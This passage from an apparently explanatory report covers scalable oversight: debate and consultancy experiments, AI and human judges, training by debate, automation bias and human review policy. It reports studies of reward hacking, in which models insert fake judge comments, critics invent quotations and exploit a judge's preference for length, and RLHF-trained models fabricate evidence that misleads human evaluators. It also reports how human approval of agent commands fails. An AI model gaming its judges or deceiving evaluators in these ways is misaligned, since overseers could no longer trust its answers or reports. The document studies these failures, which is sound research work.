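Researchers often present debate's win over consultancy as the main evidence for debate, so it matters how hard consultancy is to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the consultant defended the false answer about half the time, and the results look very different if we separate those sessions from the others.

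| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one, an average of 60%. With debate they were right about 70% of the time, noticeably less often than with a truthful consultant. If judges reacted the same way whatever the consultant's record, a consultant who was right 70% of the time would also bring them to about 70% (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%). One who was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%, although judges who simply agreed with that consultant would score 90%.

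The problem is worse with credulous AI judges. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one early AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If such a judge believes the consultant just as often when the consultant is wrong, its accuracy is about 50%, and almost any procedure that makes it trust the consultant less will look like an improvement.

Open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it prefers, is a fairer comparison for everyday use. Defenders of assigned consultancy reply that oversight matters most when an AI system is trying to mislead people, and that a consultant who must defend falsehoods imitates this. Both comparisons are legitimate. If judges do better with debate than with an assigned consultant, this shows that debate protects them from a persuasive liar, but not that a company would get better judgements by adding a second AI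 system to one that is usually right.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues made judging harder by choosing judges so that about half held a false general belief about the topic. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them. The study collected 507 human judgements, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

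Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The 16-point gain is larger than the one in the Covid-19 study, but these judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 judges, a sample so small that the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way. The result therefore does not clearly rule out guessing.

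Results from a separate group also suggest that the improvement was real. This group read debates of the same kind, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before its members discussed them together. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the group's starting accuracy was not unusually low.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to related questions. After the debate about US policy, some judges had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because judges who answered the original question had almost the same final accuracy. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the gap between the two groups could plausibly have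 been 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

People were right more often when they were highly confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct. People were at least 85% confident in 28% of these judgements, and 75% of those were correct. An institution could use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a more expert reviewer.

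AI judges responded much less consistently. The next table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not give them any belief to start from.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
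| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate gave them little new information and could mislead them. Gemma, a very small model, went from fairly good to no better than guessing.

The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Debate then helped some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, because the judges with true beliefs improved and those with false beliefs got worse. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its view may only have been following the first instruction.

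### Panels of judges

If single judges are unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues reused the human judgements to work out what small groups would have decided by voting. Simple voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

Most of that gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the same data were already right 61.3% of the time after it. Weighted voting added about four points, which could easily be chance with only about 72 groups. Condorcet's theorem predicts a similarly small benefit, with a majority of three independent judges being right about 67% of the time if each is right 61.3% of the time.

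Discussion did not improve the human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because some panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the right answer.

The majority's opinion swayed judges more than the truth did in these uniform panels. In panels of three that could end without a consensus, judges who were alone in holding a true belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who were alone in holding a false belief adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where lone judges gave up the right answer in 18.7% of cases and adopted it in 25.8%. Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the diverse judges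 differed in assigned personality as well as model, so we cannot tell which kind of diversity helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when opposition will help. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, chose its own answer, and a critic then decided whether to agree. They compared this setup with open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it judged to be false.

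The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For wrong answers, the F1 score combines the share of them that the judge rejects with the share of rejections that are justified. The F1 score for right answers works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This measure heavily penalises judges who always agree with the proposer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

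Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. One of the three gains was 14 points with the main instructions to the judge but 7 with simpler ones. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment had not done this.

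Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the others.

The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be much better at checking answers than at producing them. Every debating model had that strength, but two pairings still failed because the judge could classify the answers about as well as the critic could.

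The judge also has to check the criticism instead of just summarising it. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input. The researchers reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, the judge did so at least 91% of the time in full debates. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, a small OpenAI model checked in 82% of cases without a critic and 31% with one. This judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking.

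The experiment cannot show whether one of the conditions would be enough, because it had only five pairings and both conditions were always present or absent together. The two conditions may also be signs of general ability, since the successful pairings used the most capable models.

It is also unclear how much the successful judges checked the critic's arguments. Their scores were within three points of the critic's own, as they would be if the judges had just adopted its verdicts. In an update that added mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) concluded that the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, which mislead both models. Also, the judge and critic always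 belonged to the same family of models and may share blind spots, so a judge could check an argument carefully and still miss what the critic missed.

Debate beat full consultancy in five of the update's eight combinations of models and tasks. The update also allows a stricter comparison with a judge who saw only the answer. Each figure below is a macro-F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge and task | Answer alone | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's first statement | Full debate |
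|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
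| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its answer made all three judges worse. Debate only brought gpt-oss-20B back to the level it would have reached with the answer alone, so its gain in mathematics disappears in the stricter comparison. By that comparison, debate clearly helped in four of the eight combinations. Even open consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat if the consultant is too verbose.

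Rebuttals did not help the judge in the first study. In the successful pairings, it gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the answers whether or not it saw the rebuttals. One independent criticism was enough, and it takes much less computing power than a debate. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic, so that benefit did not come simply from using more computing power.

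A commenter on the update objected that this is hardly debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. On that view, Elasky and colleagues tested a judge with a good assistant. The objection is fair if debate has to protect people from AI systems that are trying to win. It matters less to a bank or journal choosing a procedure, because a good assistant would meet its needs.

### Letting the experts settle it

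Jiang and colleagues compared debate with joint resolution, their cooperative method in which two experts look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. They used 620 difficult academic questions on which two AI models had disagreed and one had been right. The weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with joint resolution and 49.2% with debate. Choosing between the two experts at random would have been right 50% of the time.

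The judges contributed almost nothing to the better result, which came almost entirely from the experts persuading each other. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer more than 99% of the time. Always accepting the first answer of whichever model was usually better would have produced 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than joint resolution. But an overseer may not know in advance which model that is, so the method still has some value.

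The advantage also depended on which models argued. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, joint resolution beat debate by only 4.3 points on average, and showing the judge both models' separate arguments did better than either method. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the advantage was 21.3 points. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, presumably because they could follow the argument for themselves.

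### Training AI systems by debate

So far, judges have used debate to decide whether an answer is right, but its inventors proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards the model when the judge approves of its answer. Over thousands of rounds, the model may learn to mislead the judge because that is easier than being right. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge in the same way, but an early result was encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates about stories the judge could not read. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a model to persuade the judges without an opponent did not make them more accurate.

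*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far, using competition mathematics. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged them without seeing the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the stronger model also acted as a critic, which received more reward when the judge had less confidence in the solution.

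Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this nearly every time. The judge also became less thorough, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's answers got worse even as its rewards kept rising.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because nobody can tell when to stop training if the answers aren't known. However, the researchers slowed the debate training to keep it stable, so part of the delay in cheating may reflect slower learning.

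The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They think training by debate will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them. The word limit has a disadvantage, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

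Even with the limit, the critic rarely behaved as the researchers had asked. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it soon stopped because it earned nothing for agreeing. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped considerably with this weakened judge, although it had made no difference with the ordinary one.

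The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. JPMorgan's model reviewers had a similar problem when they objected to the spreadsheets.

Another of their results counts against the simplest argument for checkable work. The researchers asked the solver to write its solutions in short numbered steps, which should make errors easier to spot, but the solver's accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps and then fell faster. The format may have interfered with the solver's reasoning, and it evidently did not stop the solver from learning to fool the judge.

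In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues found that debate improved the solver's answers even as the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver probably kept improving because the judge was still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Debate can therefore be useful for training even when the judge's verdict is no help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

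Kenton and colleagues suggest that their results were better than the other experiment's partly because their problems were harder. The solver in the other experiment could already solve most of the problems it was given, so it had little to learn except how to persuade.

### What explains the mixed results

The results differ largely because some opponents gave the judge something useful that the judge lacked and others did not. In the hidden-story experiments, the opponent provided a quotation. Carro and colleagues think the same explanation fits their results, since the human judges had never heard of most of the topics and the AI judges had probably read about them in training. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judge could see everything, but the critic found an error that the judge would have missed. The judge also has to be able to use what the opponent provides. Levett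 and Kovera's jurors apparently could not use an explanation of bad methods, while Austin and Kovera's jurors could use a question about a missing control group.

Some of the remaining variation in results comes from the choice of baseline. Judges nearly always do better with debate than with a consultant who must lie half the time, but they do better with debate than alone much less consistently.

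It is unclear from this explanation how large the gap between judge and debater should be. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when judge and debaters were the same model, which suggests that a medium gap is best. The results for Carro and colleagues' AI judges roughly fit this pattern, but their human judges benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest. People and small AI models may have such different weaknesses that it makes little sense to place them on one scale.

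The evidence on rebuttals also conflicts. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, while Kenton and colleagues found that in training they helped only a weakened judge. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and favouring those a judge liked best. Rebuttals improved the chosen solutions on programming problems and visual puzzles but made them worse on formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal can expose a false criticism, but it also gives the proposer another chance to persuade the judge, and it is not clear which effect will be stronger on a new task.

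Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic helped but that making the critic more persuasive produced no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and much less optimisation than real training would involve, so a trained critic may start to help only after the solver has learned to get past an untrained one.

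Differences in method make these comparisons harder. Some researchers measure the judge's accuracy, while others measure the quality of the answers after training. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual debate experiments do not generalise to other methods of oversight. Nearly all the experiments also use questions with one definite answer, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect when a question has no such answer. A wider gap in skill may also become a problem. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill, but the overseer's chances fell in every game as the other side became stronger.

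## When do reviewers check the work and when do they defer?

An opposing argument gives a judge something to check, but the judge may accept somebody's verdict without checking it, as some of Elasky and colleagues' AI judges seem to have done. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how often the work is wrong.

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A reviewer flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and each flag reverses the answer. The table shows the results for a mediocre system and a good one.

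| | System errs 200 times | System errs 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the reviewer corrects | 160 | 16 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer misses | 40 | 4 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 80 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 120 | 102 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |

The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but removes 80 errors from the first set of answers and adds 82 to the second. Review improves accuracy only if

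*wrong answers ÷ right answers > false-alarm rate ÷ sensitivity*

For this reviewer the right-hand side is 10% ÷ 80%, or one eighth, so reviewing improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than one time in nine. If the system is wrong less often than that, the reviewer would be more accurate by always deferring, but then all 20 remaining errors pass. An institution might still want the review, which spoils 98 correct answers and catches 16 errors, if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a spoiled answer (98 ÷ 16 ≈ 6.1).

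### People who knew the system was usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and his co-authors tested real reviewers in this position. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their best guess, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They were warned that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

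Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well these people told right answers from wrong ones. The model was wrong 192 times, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of those cases (38%). They reached 71% accuracy overall, so they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. By the rule above, reviewers with those rates improve on a system only if it is wrong at least about a third of the time.

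Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer when the participant asked, despite getting the question wrong beforehand. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. So people did some real checking, but it worked in only about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong. It might work less often with a newer model that contradicts itself less.

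Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before they began. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they made people's stated probabilities less accurate, with Brier scores about 14% worse. Participants who had not read both arguments trusted the model more. This usually served them well because the model was right three times in four, but it might not have with a less reliable model.

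Telling people about a bonus made no difference, but the bonus was unusual. The researchers offered people £6 if another AI system's accuracy rose by ten percentage points when it imitated their way of questioning the model. Nobody earned the bonus, although imitating one participant's long conversations raised the system's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its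 answer.

The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Domain experts later judged that, in the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each right answer, did about as well as the first.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants took the absence of a contradiction as support. One, who didn't know enough to judge a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But a wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and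 confirming one of them supports the conclusion only if a wrong argument would have been less likely than a correct one to include it.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this small group, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Luck alone would normally produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions, so most of the people who saw the answer probably got the same questions right and wrong as GPT-4. Seeing its answer seems to have raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered those of the best.

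The participants were lay people using simple methods on hard questions, and the researchers warn that readers can infer little from the results about stronger methods such as a full debate. But an unaided internet search is roughly what most people do when they check an AI answer at all.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

The results look inconsistent with the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by an AI model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without help.

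| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people who talked to the model more did worse. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they did not consult the model. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

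That strategy can beat both parties without anyone checking anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person knows 40 of 100 answers and that the model is right 60% of the time, on those questions and on the rest. The person answers 40 correctly and copies the model on the other 60, of which 36 are right, for a total of 76. In general, the gain over the model alone is

*share the person knows × share the model gets wrong*

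Here the gain is 40% × 40%, or 16 points. If the model improves until it is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 2 points. The person could never spot the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions, which overseers of a very capable system would need to do.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also doesn't fit the stories, which people knew almost nothing about in advance. Bowman and colleagues report that participants checked the model on these by asking for quotations and looking them up in the story, which worked because they had the text. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which helped them work out when to trust the model. Real overseers usually get no such feedback.

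A review of the wider research also found that results depend on who knows more. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI system, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI system was better. Most of the systems were not generative AI, and the loss was no longer clear when the researchers looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

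The loss appears again in their update. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons bear on that second figure, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The shortfall may also be somewhat exaggerated, because whichever side scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, and the combination is compared with that inflated score. The results also varied enormously, and the automated process may have made mistakes that the researchers' small audits missed.

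### Habitual approval

A reviewer may also stop checking without deciding to. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it, affects experts as well as lay people. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

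Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The reviewer in the first table would therefore probably catch less than 80% of the errors if the system's error rate fell from 20% to 2%. The reviewer's false-alarm rate would probably fall too, so the review might do less harm, but more of the 20 errors would get through.

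Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one request in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't cause harm if approved because nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. If the testers also rejected about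 3% of ordinary requests, as real users do, their approval was slight evidence that a command was safe, but they were close to rubber-stamping.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic published these results in an announcement promoting the automated check and did not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment. The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk.

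The same users are much more critical of Claude's plans of work, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands, and users don't need to know about computer security to see that a plan isn't what they asked for. Users also find ways to avoid the frequent requests to approve commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, so asking for more approvals can lead to less review.

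### Training AI systems on approval

Careless approval does more damage when developers also use it to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people like, or that a second model predicts people will like. If people approve answers carelessly, the model is more likely to learn reward hacking, which means getting high rewards without doing the task well.

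In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had three minutes for a question about a long story and ten minutes for a computer program. Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct, but people accepted far more of the wrong ones. On the stories, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with one source of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

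The judges spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, so they had not become lazier. On the stories, the model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for false answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests they wrote, and the programs often passed them all. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people much less often.

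Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model supplying the rewards did not see the stories at all. The model being trained therefore often could not find the right answer and earned nothing extra for finding it, so it had little to learn except persuasion. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and it no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

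Wen's team replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers cannot read everything either. That is true of many reviewers, but the original paper presented the set-up as ordinary training and did not mention the cuts. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in normal training is therefore uncertain, but the experiment still shows that people can become much worse at judging answers while trying just as hard.

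### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many governments require a person to review or approve automated decisions in case they are mistaken. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued against relying on them.

He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, which is to catch an algorithm's errors and biases and make sensible exceptions. He also argues that requiring them to do so can make matters worse. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that it could not defend as a replacement for its caseworkers. If a caseworker has to approve each result, the agency can present the algorithm as only advice. The public believes somebody is checking, and when a family wrongly loses its benefits, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker. The caseworker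 may also face the same kind of pressure to approve as JPMorgan's model reviewers did.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency intends. The public could then review that justification.

Some field evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm gives call workers a risk score when somebody reports possible child abuse. A technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and could notice when a score did not fit.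 Although they were less expert than the algorithm in one respect, this information put them in a much stronger position than reviewers who see only the algorithm's output.

Defenders of human review can also reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A person can listen to an appeal, consider circumstances missing from the database, and take responsibility for a decision. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify telling the public that reviewers will catch mistakes.

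The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is probably a weak protection. Participants in both of Recchia's experiments knew the model was sometimes wrong, but most could not tell when.

### Remedies

One popular remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others in which people working with AI did worse if they saw its answer before they could try the problem themselves. But in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI system, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first may therefore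 reduce deference without improving judgement. All of Recchia's participants gave an initial answer, but this helped them little, presumably because their answers were right 55% of the time and gave them no good reason to reject answers that were right 75% of the time.

Other ways of making people think first have shown some benefit. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several with 199 people, such as making them wait for the AI system's suggestion or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which may discourage companies from using them.

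Explanations help if they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made it much quicker to check the proposed route. Explanations did not help when checking them took as much work as the maze itself. This fits the results with the stories, where a quotation saved people from reading 5,000 words, and the failure of GPT-4's research suggestions, which often required knowledge of law or surgery that participants could not acquire in 20 minutes. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation, but the experiments it compared differed in many other ways.

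Institutions can also add known errors to the work so that reviewers encounter errors more often. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an organisation added 100 known errors to the 1,000 answers that contain 20 real ones, the error rate that reviewers encountered would rise from 2% to about 11%. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Misses fell largely because people became more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose too. Known errors also let the organisation measure each reviewer's sensitivity continuously, which would reveal figures like the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial that otherwise stay hidden. The added errors have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

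The most promising remedy may be to review less and choose the cases well. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening tested this with about 80,000 women, and Kristina Lång and colleagues reported the first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). For half the women, two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. These radiologists also saw the AI system's scores. They detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the group without AI, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm, and radiologists are not lay reviewers, but the trial shows that concentrating expert attention need not reduce detection.

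A less expert reviewer can also choose which answers an expert checks. In the first table, the reviewer made the good system's answers worse because each flag reversed an answer. If each flag instead sent the answer to an expert who judged it correctly, the expert would read 114 answers instead of 1,000, correct 16 of the 20 errors and introduce no new ones. The reviewer would then be very useful, even though 86% of its objections are wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. The institution should also send the expert a random sample of unflagged answers, because otherwise it won't learn what kinds of error the reviewer misses.

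### When the expert is the one who is wrong

Sending disagreements to an expert assumes that the expert is more reliable than the system, an assumption that is becoming less certain. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished theoretical physics calculations and compared their answers with solutions by the experts who had set the problems. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had failed only one problem under realistic conditions.

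A disagreement is evidence that one side is wrong, but which side is more likely to be wrong depends on their usual error rates. Suppose an expert gets 5% of problems wrong, independently of the system. If the system gets 40% wrong, it is the one that is wrong in about 93% of the cases where exactly one of them is. If the system gets 2% wrong, that share falls to about 28%, and the expert is wrong in the rest. An institution that automatically sided with the expert would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one in most of those cases.

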